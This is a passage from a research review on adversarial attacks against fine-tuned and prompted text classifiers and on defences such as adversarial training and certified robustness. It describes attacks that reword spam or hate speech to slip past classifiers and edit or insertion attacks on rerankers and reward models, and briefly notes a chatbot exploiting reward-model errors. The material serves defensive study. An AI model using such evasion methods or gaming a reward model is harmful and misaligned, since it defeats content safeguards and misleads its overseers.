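| GPT-2-medium | 45.2 → 49.1 | 35.0 → 44.5 | 41.3 → 42.3 |
| GPT-2-large | 46.0 → 45.6 | 43.0 → 44.4 | 43.7 → 44.4 |
| BERT | 43.6 → 55.8 | 47.0 → 51.6 | 49.0 → 51.5 |
| BERT-large | 48.5 → 51.3 | 50.0 → 49.5 | 49.1 → 51.6 |
| RoBERTa | 46.5 → 55.7 | 34.8 → 44.5 | 43.1 → 46.9 |
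| RoBERTa-large | 50.3 → 46.3 | 35.5 → 47.4 | 36.0 → 40.3 |
| GPT-2-xl (LoRA) | 50.9 → 55.1 | 52.7 → 54.7 | 44.8 → 46.5 |
| Gemma 2B (LoRA) | 57.5 → 61.1 | 67.7 → 58.7 | 42.6 → 49.9 |
| Phi-2 (LoRA) | 51.4 → 51.9 | 59.1 → 51.3 | 39.6 → 43.2 |

The attack success rate rose in 25 of the 30 cases. Ordinary accuracy often rose too, so an engineer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem. GPT-2's accuracy on gender bias rose from 76.3% to 79.1%, while the attack success rate rose by 20.4% in relative terms, or about eight percentage points. The paper's text reports this 20.4% increase as the result for hate speech, but its results table shows a rise of only 1.9% for hate speech.

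Some of the smaller changes may be noise. In a separate experiment, the same team measured the attack success rate twice on what appears to be the same BERT model and got 30.5% and 33.1%. Even excluding changes of 2.6 points or less, rises clearly outnumber falls, 16 to three.

The effect of task order is hard to predict. Training on political bias before gender bias raised TextFooler's success rate against BERT from 61.8% to 77.3%, but lowered it against RoBERTa-large from 73.8% to 61.3%. Counting each first task and each attack separately, the success rate rose in 67 of 84 comparisons with full fine-tuning and 21 of 36 with LoRA. Turbal and colleagues suggest that forgetting may play a smaller role with LoRA because the pretrained weights stay frozen. But the models they trained with LoRA were also the largest, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of LoRA from that of model size.

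The two-round models also saw 21 times as many examples as the one-round models, so the extra vulnerability could come from switching tasks, from the content of the other dataset or from more training. A model fine-tuned in one round on 12,600 examples of the target task would have helped to distinguish these explanations. The experiment had no condition without fine-tuning, so it shows that an extra round tends to increase vulnerability but doesn't measure the effect of the original round.

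*Adversarial Robustness of Open-source Text Classification Models and Fine-Tuning Chains* (2024) reports a similar pattern in ten classifiers, each compared with a further fine-tuned version of itself. Under six attacks on four datasets, further fine-tuning made all eight BERT-type models less robust, by 16.8% on average, and both ELECTRA models more robust. Further fine-tuning therefore does not always reduce robustness, though two pairs are too few to show that ELECTRA's design is the reason.

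### How full fine-tuning can distort pretrained features

Freezing the pretrained network and training only a new head cannot overwrite what the network learned. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, explain why this might help a model handle unfamiliar inputs better.

Their theory concerns a simplified network that computes vᵀBx, where the matrix B extracts features from an input x, and the vector v is the head. For a training example with correct answer y, the gradient of the squared error with respect to B is

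2(vᵀBx − y) v xᵀ.

Every update to B is therefore a multiple of some training input xᵀ. If a direction u is at right angles to all the training inputs, then xᵀu = 0, and the features Bu never change. Fine-tuning changes the features of familiar inputs but not those of inputs in directions like u, and the same head has to work for both.

A small invented example shows how this causes errors. Suppose the correct output is x₁ + x₂, but x₂ is zero in all the training data. The pretrained network computes b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ with b₁ = b₂ = 1, which is correct, and the head multiplies the result by v, which starts at 0. If the engineer freezes the network and trains only the head, v rises to 1 and the model is right about every input. If the engineer trains everything in small steps, v and b₁ grow together until their product is 1, at about v = 0.79 and b₁ = 1.27. The model then fits the training data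 perfectly, but b₂ is still 1, so for an input with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, it outputs 0.79 instead of 1.

The example also suggests a remedy, training the head alone first and then the whole network. Once v has reached 1, no error remains, so the second stage leaves b₁ unchanged. Kumar and colleagues compared the three methods on ten image benchmarks whose test images differ from the training images, for example photographs instead of sketches. The table shows average accuracy in per cent.

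| Method | Images like the training data | Shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Frozen network, trained head | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Head first, then full fine-tuning | 85.7 | 68.9 |

Stopping training early did not close the gap. Full fine-tuning reached only 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for the frozen network, even with the stopping point and learning rate chosen on the shifted images themselves.

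Full fine-tuning did better than freezing on the two benchmarks whose test images closely resemble the training images, and it could also do better when the pretrained features were poorer. The direct evidence for the mechanism is modest. On one benchmark, fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images only 13% further than those of shifted images, whereas in the simplified network some features would not move at all. Training the head first made both movements nearly 20 times smaller, which fits the theory better.

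These are all image results. Adversarial examples are also a different problem, because replacing three words in a film review is a small change to a familiar kind of text. The theory does not directly predict that a frozen BERT would resist TextFooler.

### Representational collapse in text models

The closest counterpart for text comes from *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse* (Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2020), which defines representational collapse as the loss, during fine-tuning, of pretrained representations that are useful for many tasks. For example, a model fine-tuned for sentiment might keep what it needs to tell praise from criticism but lose information about whether two questions mean the same thing.

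To measure this, they fine-tuned RoBERTa on sentiment, froze it and trained a single new layer on top for each of six other GLUE tasks. Standard fine-tuning did worse on these tasks than every alternative they tried. They also fine-tuned one model on four tasks in turn and checked after each stage how well a new layer could still classify sentiment. The scores dropped under standard fine-tuning and were much steadier under their own method.

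That method adds a penalty to the loss. It puts a small amount of random noise z into the model's input vectors and penalises any change in the predicted probabilities:

L + λ KL(f(x), f(x + z)),

where L is the ordinary loss, KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A related approach, which *Representation Projection Invariance Mitigates Representation Collapse* (2022) describes, keeps the fine-tuned weights close to the pretrained ones. *How Should Pre-Trained Language Models Be Fine-Tuned Towards Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) applies a similar idea to attacks, by encouraging the model to retain pretrained information while it trains on altered texts.

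Representational collapse would explain why a model fine-tuned on sentiment is a poor starting point for other tasks. Aghajanyan and colleagues did not attack their models, so their results don't show whether collapse also makes a model easier to fool about sentiment. The gains that some researchers got from retraining only the last layer are evidence against a complete collapse, since a new last layer can only use features that the fine-tuned network still has.

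*Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) tests this more directly by attacking models fine-tuned with and without LoRA. Accuracy fell sharply in both cases, and LoRA made the models no less robust. LoRA leaves the pretrained weights in place, so it should have given clear protection if overwriting those weights were the main cause of vulnerability to attacks. The result is not conclusive, because a LoRA update can still change a network's features a great deal.

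### Heavy fine-tuning and rare classes

The evidence that fine-tuning does damage is strongest for rare classes, though most of it comes from image models. *LT-Soups* (Aminbeidokhti, Roy and colleagues, 2025) compared full fine-tuning of CLIP, a model pretrained on images and their captions, with lighter methods such as LoRA, both with logit adjustment, on versions of an image dataset with varying degrees of imbalance. The lighter methods averaged 76.4% accuracy on classes with at most 100 training images, compared with 70.2% for full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning did better on more common classes, with 87.0% compared with 84.3%. Overall accuracy was almost the same, so the better choice depends on how many of the classes are rare and how much they matter.

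Ben Baruch, Biham and colleagues (2026) used the pretrained model as the baseline in *Cross-Prompt Inference Mitigates Rare-Class Suppression in Imbalanced VLM Finetuning*. They fine-tuned models that take an image and a written prompt and output a class name, using ten common and ten rare classes from each of several datasets. In the main experiment on Food-101, a set of food photographs, each common class had up to 750 images and each rare class had five.

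During fine-tuning, accuracy on the common classes quickly approached 100%, while accuracy on the rare classes fell below its starting level. Rare-class accuracy fell further when more of the rare images were removed, and it fell most when a rare class looked like a common one. On Food-101, fine-tuning lowered average recall over all 20 classes from 86.4% to 81.9%. On the other five datasets it raised the average, so anyone checking only the average would have seen an improvement.

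They then reduced the effect of fine-tuning inside the trained network. Each layer adds something to the vector h that passes through the network. They split this addition into P, which the pretrained layer would have added, and F, the extra part due to fine-tuning:

h_next = h + P + λF.

Setting λ to 1 gives the fine-tuned model, and setting it to 0 more or less restores the pretrained model. On Food-101, recall on rare classes was 67.9% with λ at 1 and 89.2% with λ at 0. On a dataset of aircraft, it was 34.3% with λ at 1 and 77.7% with λ at 0. This mainly confirms that the model was better at rare classes before fine-tuning.

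Fine-tuning had apparently suppressed the model's knowledge of the rare classes without erasing it. The prompts described the classes, and using a different description from the one in training raised recall on Food-101's rare classes by six points on average, with no retraining.

The text models that rated cyber threats shifted similarly towards the common class after fine-tuning. But a pretrained text model does not always recognise the rare class well before fine-tuning. For instance, it may classify records poorly into a hospital's own billing categories until it has been trained on labelled examples.

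### Models that are only prompted

Some of these attacks can also fool models that have only been prompted, so fine-tuning is not necessary for them to work. In *From Insight to Exploit*, Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025) prompted GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, two general-purpose models from 2024, to detect spam, hate speech, toxic comments and fake news without training them on any of these tasks. Another language model then reworded the harmful messages to get them past the classifier. It often succeeded, and in several tests it got most of the messages through. An older attack that relies on a fixed list of edits, such as typos and synonyms, almost never worked.

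Prompted classifiers can therefore be fooled too, although the simple edits that worked against earlier models may not be enough. The success rates probably include some invalid examples, because a language model checked whether each message had kept its meaning. Sultana and colleagues read the results and found that one version of the attack on Llama produced many messages that were much shorter than the originals and contained only fragments of them.

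Their experiment does not show whether fine-tuning makes a model more or less vulnerable, since they did not run the full attack on a fine-tuned version of the same model. The developers of these models had already fine-tuned them to follow instructions. That training does not seem to make models immune to attack. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Large Language Models* found that Google's T5 and its instruction-tuned version, Flan-T5, both lost a lot of accuracy under attack.

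### Whether the training data matter more

Another explanation is that the fine-tuning data matter more than the act of fine-tuning. Dang, Le and Le (2024), in *A Curious Case of Searching for the Correlation between Training Data*, tried to predict how vulnerable a model would be from its training data alone. They proceeded as follows:

1. They drew many small training sets from nine public collections, including news items, product reviews and banking queries.
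2. For each set, they computed 13 properties, such as the number of classes, the length of the texts, the number of different tokens, the skew of the labels and how far apart the classes lie when a sentence encoder turns the texts into vectors.
3. They fine-tuned a model on each set and averaged the success rates of four attacks, including TextFooler and BERT-Attack.
4. They trained a random forest, a simple prediction method that combines many decision trees, to predict the average success rate from the 13 properties.

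For new training sets from the same collections, the random forest's predictions were off by an average of 3.7 percentage points for BERT and 2.5 for RoBERTa. For collections it had not seen, the average error was about 4.5 points for both. Models tended to be more robust when their training sets had more varied vocabulary and less robust when the sets had more classes. The distances between classes also had a strong influence, but the paper describes the direction of this effect in ways that are hard to reconcile. In one figure, well-separated clusters of texts are associated with greater vulnerability, while the discussion attributes the weakness of models with many classes to overlapping clusters.

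Accurate prediction does not show that the training data cause the vulnerability. Dang and colleagues took the texts they attacked from the same collections as the training texts. A collection of long reviews provides long training texts, but it also gives the attacker more words to change. The properties may therefore predict how easy the test texts are to attack, regardless of the model's training data. To separate these explanations, a researcher could train models on different data and attack them all on the same texts. The nine collections also include two-label and five-label versions of both Amazon and Yelp reviews, so a collection held out from the random forest may closely resemble one it was trained on. Dang and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overlooked other confounding factors and call for causal studies.

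Some experiments on shortcuts and rare classes changed only the training data. Adding training pairs reduced BERT's reliance on word overlap, and Ben Baruch and colleagues worsened performance on rare classes by removing images of them. The models were fine-tuned with or without these changes, so the difference must come from the data.

### The causal claims these comparisons support

Fine-tuning on skewed data can cause the image-and-text models to become worse at a rare class than they were before. The same is probably true of text models, but this is less well tested. Avoiding fine-tuning may not be necessary, since adding examples of the rare class or using a lighter fine-tuning method may preserve much of what the model knew.

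The evidence on attacks supports only the narrower claim that another round of fine-tuning usually makes smaller models easier to fool. None of these experiments ran the same attack on the same texts against prompted, frozen and fully fine-tuned versions of a single model while checking that the altered texts kept their labels. Without that comparison, the pretrained model may already have had the weakness, so high attack success rates against fine-tuned classifiers are not evidence that fine-tuning created it.

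## Whether robust training and certified defences work

Engineers can try to make a model more resistant to attacks during fine-tuning, usually through adversarial training, in which a program perturbs each training example to raise the model's loss, then adjusts the weights to lower it again. The common versions for language models usually raise accuracy under attack by only a few percentage points. Some versions protect much better, but they reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs or rely on the defender knowing which words the attacker will substitute. Certified defences provide proofs of robustness as well as test scores, but the proofs cover only small changes to the input.

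### Training on the worst small change

Standard fine-tuning looks for weights θ that minimise the average loss. Adversarial training instead minimises the average of the worst loss near each example:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(X + δ), y) ],

where E is the average over the training examples, X holds the word vectors of a text, y is its label, δ is a change to the vectors, and ε is the largest change allowed. Text can't change gradually, but word vectors can, so the program can follow the gradient to a harmful change. The changed vectors usually don't correspond to any real sentence.

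Suppose a model represents each text as two numbers, x₁ and x₂, computes the score 3x₁ + 4x₂, and labels the text positive if the score is above zero. The most harmful change of length 0.1 to a positive text is (−0.06, −0.08), which lowers the score by 0.5. Adversarial training, which trains the model on such changes, therefore pushes the scores of positive texts above 0.5, so that no change of that length can flip their labels.

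A deep network has no simple formula for the worst change. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, approximate it with gradient steps. For each batch of examples, their program does the following:

1. Add a small random change δ to the word vectors.
2. Run the model on the changed vectors, and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights and with respect to δ.
3. Save the gradient for the weights. Move δ a fixed distance in the direction that raises the loss most, and shrink it if it is now larger than ε.
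4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a few times, then update the weights once, using the average of the saved gradients.

An older method, projected gradient descent (PGD), searches for δ in the same way but trains the model only on the final version. FreeLB also trains it on the intermediate versions, with almost no extra computation.

Zhu and colleagues used FreeLB to improve ordinary accuracy and explicitly set security aside. It raised BERT's overall GLUE score from 78.3 to 79.4 and RoBERTa's from 88.5 to 88.8. They describe changes to word vectors as strictly stronger than changes to words, because a vector can be moved to points that no real word occupies. This is true only if ε, the limit on the size of the change, is large enough to reach the replacement words too. If ε is small, a model can withstand every permitted change to its vectors and still fail when a word is replaced with a synonym.

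### Penalties for unstable predictions

Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, keep the ordinary loss and add a penalty for predictions that change too easily:

L(θ) + λ × average of [ max over ‖x̃ − x‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(f(x̃), f(x)) ],

where x̃ is the changed version of the word vectors x, ℓ measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. FreeLB compares the prediction for the changed vectors with the true label, while SMART compares it with the model's own prediction for the original. Suppose a model gives "positive" a probability of 0.9 for the original and 0.6 for the changed version. The label is the same, but ℓ is 0.54, so training still pushes the two predictions together.

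SMART also limits how far the model can move in one update by adding a second penalty, which grows with the difference between the new model's predictions and those of a recent average of earlier models. Jiang and colleagues intended this to preserve knowledge from pretraining. SMART raised BERT's accuracy from 63.5% to 71.2% on RTE, a small entailment dataset, and from 84.5% to 85.6% on MultiNLI.

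R3F, the method that Aghajanyan and colleagues proposed against representational collapse, uses a similar penalty but adds random noise instead of searching for the worst change. This saves computation, but random noise rarely points in a harmful direction. In the two-number example, the change (0.08, −0.06) is as long as the worst one but leaves the score unchanged. With 768 numbers, a random direction typically has a cosine of only about 0.04 with the gradient. Cohen, Simai and Shaham (2026), in *Small Data, Big Noise*, prefer gradient-guided changes for this reason.

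Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models*, applied a penalty like SMART's during the second half of BERT's pretraining, then fine-tuned the model in the standard way. Accuracy on MultiNLI was 85.8%, compared with 84.5% for ordinary pretraining and 85.0% for ordinary pretraining that took about as long. They also report substantial gains in robustness, but they measured these on fixed collections of difficult questions, such as ANLI, and not with attacks that search for the tested model's errors.

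### Scores on AdvGLUE and under new attacks

Wang and colleagues tested several of these methods on AdvGLUE, their human-checked collection of adversarial examples. One was InfoBERT, which combines adversarial training with a limit on how much information the model's representations keep about the input.

| Model and training | GLUE | AdvGLUE |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, standard | 85.76 | 33.68 |
| BERT, SMART | 85.70 | 30.29 |
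| RoBERTa, standard | 91.44 | 50.21 |
| RoBERTa, SMART | 92.62 | 53.71 |
| RoBERTa, FreeLB | 92.28 | 50.47 |
| RoBERTa, InfoBERT | 89.06 | 46.04 |

SMART's gain with RoBERTa comes mostly from one task. It raised accuracy on RTE, which has only 304 of the 4,978 examples, from 45.4% to 70.4%. SMART averages 49.5 on the other four tasks, compared with 51.4 for standard training. The way Wang and colleagues selected the examples also slightly disadvantages the standard BERT and RoBERTa.

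FreeLB left RoBERTa's average accuracy unchanged, but its effect varied widely between tests. Accuracy fell from 57% to 53% on typos and from 60% to 53% on word swaps that fit the context, while it rose from 38% to 67% on human-written tests of negation and the order of events. FreeLB seems to have improved RoBERTa's general language ability more than its resistance to rewording, which fits FreeLB's original purpose.

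AdvGLUE is a fixed set of examples, so it doesn't test a defended model against attacks aimed at that model. In 2025, Zhu, Liu and colleagues retested the methods in *Adaptive Adversarial Training for Balancing Model Robustness and Standard Performance* by running new attacks against each trained BERT. The table shows accuracy in per cent before and after the TextFooler attack on film-review sentences (SST-2) and news topics (AG's News).

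| Training | SST-2 before | SST-2 after | AG's News before | AG's News after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.3 | 8.1 | 91.9 | 20.5 |
| InfoBERT | 91.7 | 10.9 | 92.0 | 19.2 |
| SMART | 91.8 | 10.5 | 92.2 | 22.5 |
| FreeLB | 92.2 | 10.0 | 91.2 | 32.3 |
| PGD | 89.1 | 13.0 | 90.8 | 37.2 |

On SST-2, FreeLB training led to 16 more correct answers out of 872, which could be chance. The gains from FreeLB and PGD on news topics are too large to be chance, but TextFooler still defeated both models on most items.

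Larger perturbations in training protect better. When Zhu, Liu and colleagues increased the step size, accuracy under attack rose and ordinary accuracy fell, until the steps became so large that training failed. They suggest that perturbation size also explains the difference between PGD and FreeLB. They approximate the loss on a perturbed example as the ordinary loss plus a term that grows with the perturbation. FreeLB averages over the early steps, when the perturbation is still small, so it gives the extra term less weight than PGD does (a total of 2 rather than 3 when there are three steps). Zhu, Liu and colleagues' own method learns how much weight to give each step. Adding it to FreeLB raised accuracy under TextFooler attack on SST-2 from 10.0% to 15.7% and lowered ordinary accuracy by about half a percentage point.

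### Training on altered texts instead of altered vectors

A defender can also train on altered sentences. Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues compared the two approaches on BERT in *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models* (2022). They produced altered sentences by translating texts into another language and back, or by running word-swap attacks during training. The table gives their results on IMDB film reviews. The second-to-last column is the average success rate of TextFooler and three other attacks.

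| Training | Accuracy (%) | TextFooler success (%) | Average attack success (%) | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.5 | 80.6 | 63.8 | 79 |
| Back-translated texts | 93.4 | 45.9 | 41.6 | 211 |
| Word swaps from BERT-Attack | 92.6 | 72.8 | 52.6 | 1,495 |
| Word swaps from A2T | 92.6 | 86.5 | 59.5 | 1,601 |
| Altered vectors, PGD | 93.8 | 94.7 | 66.2 | 158 |
| Altered vectors, smoothness penalty | 93.2 | 91.5 | 71.4 | 163 |

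Both methods that altered vectors made TextFooler more successful, although PGD gave the best ordinary accuracy. This partly conflicts with the 2025 retest, in which PGD raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler on IMDB from 24.5% to 26.3%. Altinisik and colleagues allowed only very small changes to the vectors, which may explain the difference.

Back-translation did best on IMDB even though it did not imitate any of the attacks. Its advantage was smaller on one-sentence reviews, where it lowered the attacks' average success rate from 62.0% to 56.5%. Altinisik and colleagues suggest that long reviews are easier to paraphrase in varied ways. Training with word swaps helped in most cases, but it took about 20 times as long as standard training and slightly lowered accuracy on unattacked text. Part of that loss may come from swaps that reverse a review's meaning without changing its label, so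 that the model trains on mislabelled examples.

Results look much better when the defender trains on the attack used in the test. Zhu, Liu and colleagues added TextFooler-altered sentences to the SST-2 training data. Accuracy under TextFooler rose from 16.1% to 52.5% with their version of PGD. They warn that many attack programs draw on the same lists of replacement words, so training on one attack can leak information about others.

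Training on altered vectors also did little to protect against typos. A deleted letter can change how the model splits a word, which moves the word's vectors far beyond a small ε. Cohen and colleagues trained DeBERTa-v3 on 1,000 examples of a task about how two words are related, then deleted a letter in the test items. Accuracy on these items was 60.7% after ordinary training and 60.8% after training on altered vectors. They then listed every version of an input with one changed character, used the gradient to estimate which would raise the loss most, and trained the model on that version. This raised accuracy to 65.1%, still far below the 89.6% that the same model scored on correctly spelled words.

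### Small training sets and adapters

Cohen and colleagues also tested whether adversarial training works better when most of the network stays frozen. They compared full fine-tuning with LoRA, BitFit (which trains only the constants that each layer adds) and adapters (small trainable modules placed inside the network). They used a small part of Banking77, a collection of bank customers' questions sorted into 77 categories. The table shows how many percentage points adversarial training added to each method's accuracy.

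| Method | Average | Clean text | Words replaced | Words deleted | Words swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 19.6 | 23.6 | 18.8 | 18.7 | 17.1 |
| BitFit | 12.8 | 16.0 | 11.2 | 12.8 | 11.3 |
| Adapter modules | 9.7 | 13.3 | 9.4 | 9.8 | 6.2 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

Cohen and colleagues suggest that adversarial training is more effective when there are fewer weights to train, while full fine-tuning may overfit the altered examples. But every method gained more on clean text than on altered text, and with LoRA the gap between the two grew by about five to seven points. Adversarial training seems mainly to have helped the models learn 77 categories from very little data. The alterations were random, so the experiment doesn't show how these models would fare against an attacker who searches for errors.

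### RIFT and the cost of stronger protection

*How Should Pre-Trained Language Models Be Fine-Tuned Towards Adversarial Robustness?* reports much larger gains. It argues that adversarial fine-tuning makes a model forget more of its pretraining than standard fine-tuning does, because perturbed texts differ from the pretraining text and training takes more passes. In its experiments on IMDB, the weights kept moving away from their pretrained values throughout adversarial fine-tuning, and they moved further when training put more emphasis on robustness.

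RIFT, the method that the paper proposes, adds a term to the loss that preserves pretrained features. The program takes a batch of reviews with the same label and keeps a frozen copy of the pretrained model. For each altered review i, it then minimises

−log [ exp s(aᵢ, tᵢ) / Σⱼ exp s(aᵢ, tⱼ) ],

where aᵢ is the vector that the fine-tuned model produces for the altered review, tⱼ is the vector that the frozen model produces for original review j, and s scores their similarity. The loss is low when the altered review is closer to its own original than to the other reviews. A model that reduced every review to "positive" or "negative" would do badly, because it couldn't tell reviews with the same label apart.

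The table shows BERT's accuracy on IMDB in per cent. Genetic, called GeneticAttack earlier, and PWWS are both synonym attacks.

| Training | No attack | Genetic | PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.1 | 38.1 | 40.7 |
| Adversarial | 74.6 | 74.8 | 68.3 |
| RIFT | 78.3 | 77.2 | 70.1 |

Adversarial training alone raised accuracy under the Genetic attack by 36.7 points, and RIFT's extra term, which is meant to prevent forgetting, added only another 2.4. The term's effect on ordinary accuracy is uncertain because the paper reports two figures for adversarial training without it, 74.6% in one table and 78.1% in another.

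The defence also had an unusual advantage because, during training, the program searched the same set of permitted word replacements that the attacks used. An attacker with a different list of synonyms might do better. Morris and colleagues' raters judged that Genetic's texts often failed to preserve meaning, so some of the replacements may also be poor synonyms. Training a model to ignore such replacements could make it ignore real differences between words, which might explain some of the lost accuracy.

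Without an attack, a model trained with RIFT misclassifies about 15 more reviews per hundred than one given standard training. If all errors are equally bad, RIFT is worthwhile only when the Genetic attack alters more than about 27% of incoming reviews. A public review site is unlikely to face attacks on that scale. A spam filter might, but its operator would also have to consider the harmless messages that the less accurate model would block.

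### MATCH-TUNING, a method tested on both failures

Few methods have results for both attacks and imbalanced data. Tong, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Fine-tuning via Perturbation and Interpolation from In-batch Instances*, tested one called MATCH-TUNING. It mixes the vectors of different texts during training instead of searching for harmful changes. The model first turns each text i in a batch into a vector hᵢ. The program then computes a matrix of similarities,

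Mᵢⱼ = exp(hᵢ · hⱼ) / Σₖ exp(hᵢ · hₖ),

and replaces each vector with a weighted average of the whole batch, zᵢ = Σⱼ Mᵢⱼhⱼ. The classification head receives zᵢ instead of hᵢ.

Suppose a batch has three texts, and the products of h₁ with h₁, h₂ and h₃ are 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head then classifies the first text from a vector that is two-thirds its own and one-third from the other two texts.

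Early in training, the model can't yet separate texts by label, so texts with other labels contribute about as much to the borrowed part as texts with the same label. They act as noise, and the model has to learn representations that are robust to it. Later, texts with the same label become more similar and supply most of the borrowed part, which draws each class into a tighter cluster. Training this way took 3% longer than standard fine-tuning, while R3F took 64% longer.

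With BERT, MATCH-TUNING raised the average AdvGLUE score from 40.24 to 44.35, compared with 41.42 for R3F. The scores come from AdvGLUE's public validation split, which Wang and colleagues built from only about a tenth of the data. The biggest gain, from 41.7% to 52.5%, was on RTE, one of the smallest tasks, so a handful of examples could account for much of the difference. Tong and colleagues averaged over three training runs, which reduces the effect of chance in training but not in which examples the split contains.

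To test the effect of imbalance, they removed some of the training examples with one label and measured recall for that label, which is the accuracy on validation examples that have it. The table shows the results for RTE in per cent.

| Share of the class kept in training | Standard | R3F | MATCH-TUNING |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 27.17 | 20.61 | 40.23 |
| 40% | 38.14 | 22.43 | 48.55 |
| 50% | 44.81 | 30.53 | 53.66 |

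MATCH-TUNING helped in all three cases. At 30%, it also raised recall from 78.5% to 83.3% on MRPC, a paraphrase dataset, but by less than one percentage point on CoLA, which tests whether a model can tell if sentences are grammatical.

Tong and colleagues do not report precision or accuracy on the other label alongside these figures, so it is unclear whether the model learned to recognise the rare class better or just predicted it more often. Moving the decision threshold could also make the model predict that class more often. They compared MATCH-TUNING with other fine-tuning methods but not with class weights or oversampling, the obvious alternatives.

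The method did little for rare groups. On MultiNLI, it raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 65.1% to 66.1%, and from 78.3% to 79.6% when combined with GroupDRO. Results for standard fine-tuning vary between studies by more than these gains.

R3F's results on RTE suggest that some robust training can harm rare classes. A penalty for changing predictions might make a model give the same answer across a wide range of similar inputs, and it could then mistake examples of a rare class for a common one. But R3F slightly improved recall on MRPC, so the harm isn't general. R3F also uses random noise, so its results are only indirect evidence about adversarial training. For image classifiers, Xu and colleagues reported in 2021 that adversarial training itself widens the accuracy gaps between classes. If the same happens with text, overall accuracy under attack could improve while the model gets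 worse at the class that matters most.

### Proofs instead of tests

A defence that withstands known attacks may still fail against new ones. Testing every rewording is impossible, because even with about six options per word, a long IMDB review can have around 6¹⁰⁸ rewordings. Certified defences instead try to prove that no permitted rewording changes the prediction. Altinisik and colleagues distinguish two main types for text: interval bound propagation and randomised smoothing.

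Interval bound propagation tracks the range of values that each number in the network could take. Suppose the permitted synonyms for a word have the values 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5 in one position of their vectors. The program replaces the value in that position, a, with the interval from 0.2 to 0.5, then calculates the possible range after each layer. If another number, b, lies between 0.1 and 0.3, then 2a − b lies between 0.1 and 0.9. If this is the final score and scores above zero mean "positive", no combination of permitted synonyms can change the label.

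The bounds are often too wide because interval arithmetic ignores how values depend on each other. If a lies between 0.2 and 0.5, then a − a is always zero, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −0.3 to 0.3. This extra width builds up over many layers until the range includes both labels and can't certify the prediction. Altinisik and colleagues also note that the method requires changes to the model's structure, which makes it hard to apply to pretrained models.

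Randomised smoothing works with any classifier. In the version based on masking, the program hides most of the words at random, classifies what is left, repeats this many times and takes a majority vote. Suppose a text has 50 words, each sample keeps five, and an attacker replaces two. The probability that a sample contains neither altered word is

(45/50) × (44/49) = 0.81.

The attack therefore affects only 19% of the possible samples. Even if all of these switched to the wrong label, the original label's vote share would fall by at most 0.19. If that share was above 0.69 before the attack, it stays above 0.5, and the prediction can't change. A more detailed analysis could certify more texts.

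The program has to estimate the vote share from a limited number of samples, so the guarantee holds only with a stated confidence. If 750 of 1,000 samples vote for a label, the true share is above 0.69 with more than 99% confidence. If only 700 do, the evidence is too weak to certify the text.

The required share rises quickly with the number of altered words, from 0.78 for three words to 0.99 for six. With seven, the simple bound can't certify any prediction. Keeping fewer words in each sample lets the bound cover more changes but gives the classifier less text to use. TextFooler changed about nine words in an average 43-word news item when it attacked BERT. Under this bound, each sample could keep only two words if the prediction had to be certified against nine arbitrary replacements.

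Hiding words may also make a model worse at rare cases. If one word in a 50-word message makes it a threat, 90% of the five-word samples will not contain that word. Most votes will then go to "harmless", and the program may certify this wrong answer with high confidence, because a certificate proves only that the prediction is stable.

Altinisik and colleagues conclude from earlier work that randomised smoothing defends well but tends to do worse in practice than adversarial training on word vectors. Its advantage is that its guarantee also holds against attacks not yet invented, provided they stay within the permitted changes. The calculation above covers only replaced words, not added sentences.

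### Whether protection carries over to other attacks

Added text is also a problem for adversarial training. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, trained models against one kind of attack and tested them against others. The models included rerankers, which sort search results by relevance, and reward models, which rate a chatbot's answers during its training, but no classifiers. Classifiers may well behave similarly, because they too are language models fine-tuned with a small output layer.

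The table shows results for a 0.6-billion-parameter reranker based on Qwen3. In the edit attack, a program misspells, deletes, duplicates or swaps parts of an irrelevant passage until the passage ranks first. The table gives the average number of steps this took, counting failures as the maximum of 512. In the insertion attack, a program adds an unrelated sentence to a relevant passage and succeeds if the passage's score goes up.

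| Trained against | Steps needed by edit attack | Success of inserted sentences (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 122 | 21.1 |
| Simple edits | 270 | 23.0 |
| Word swaps guided by gradients | 202 | 21.8 |
| Altered vectors (PGD) | 168 | 20.1 |
| Inserted text | 112 | 0.2 |
| All four | 273 | 0.3 |

Training against edits or swaps gave no useful protection against inserted sentences, and training against inserted text made edit attacks slightly easier. Protection carried over between simple edits and word swaps, which are more alike. In the reward model, however, training against inserted text also helped against edits, reducing the edit attack's success rate from 93% to 85%. Combining all four methods gave the broadest protection without reducing the quality of the reranker's search results.

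Even with combined training, the edit attack eventually succeeded against the reranker 81% of the time. Tamber and colleagues allowed the attack hundreds of steps, and they warn that shorter attacks make models look much more robust than they are. The defence slowed attacks, which helps if an operator can limit queries, but an attacker who can keep trying would usually still succeed.

Tamber and colleagues also tested the reward models against an adaptive opponent, a chatbot trained to earn high scores from them. Such a chatbot can learn to exploit a reward model's errors instead of giving better answers. They trained one chatbot with an ordinary reward model and another with a reward model that had received the combined training. In their main comparison, another language model preferred the second chatbot's answers 46.3% of the time and the first's 42.6%, with the rest tied.

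## Whether larger and newer models remove the problem

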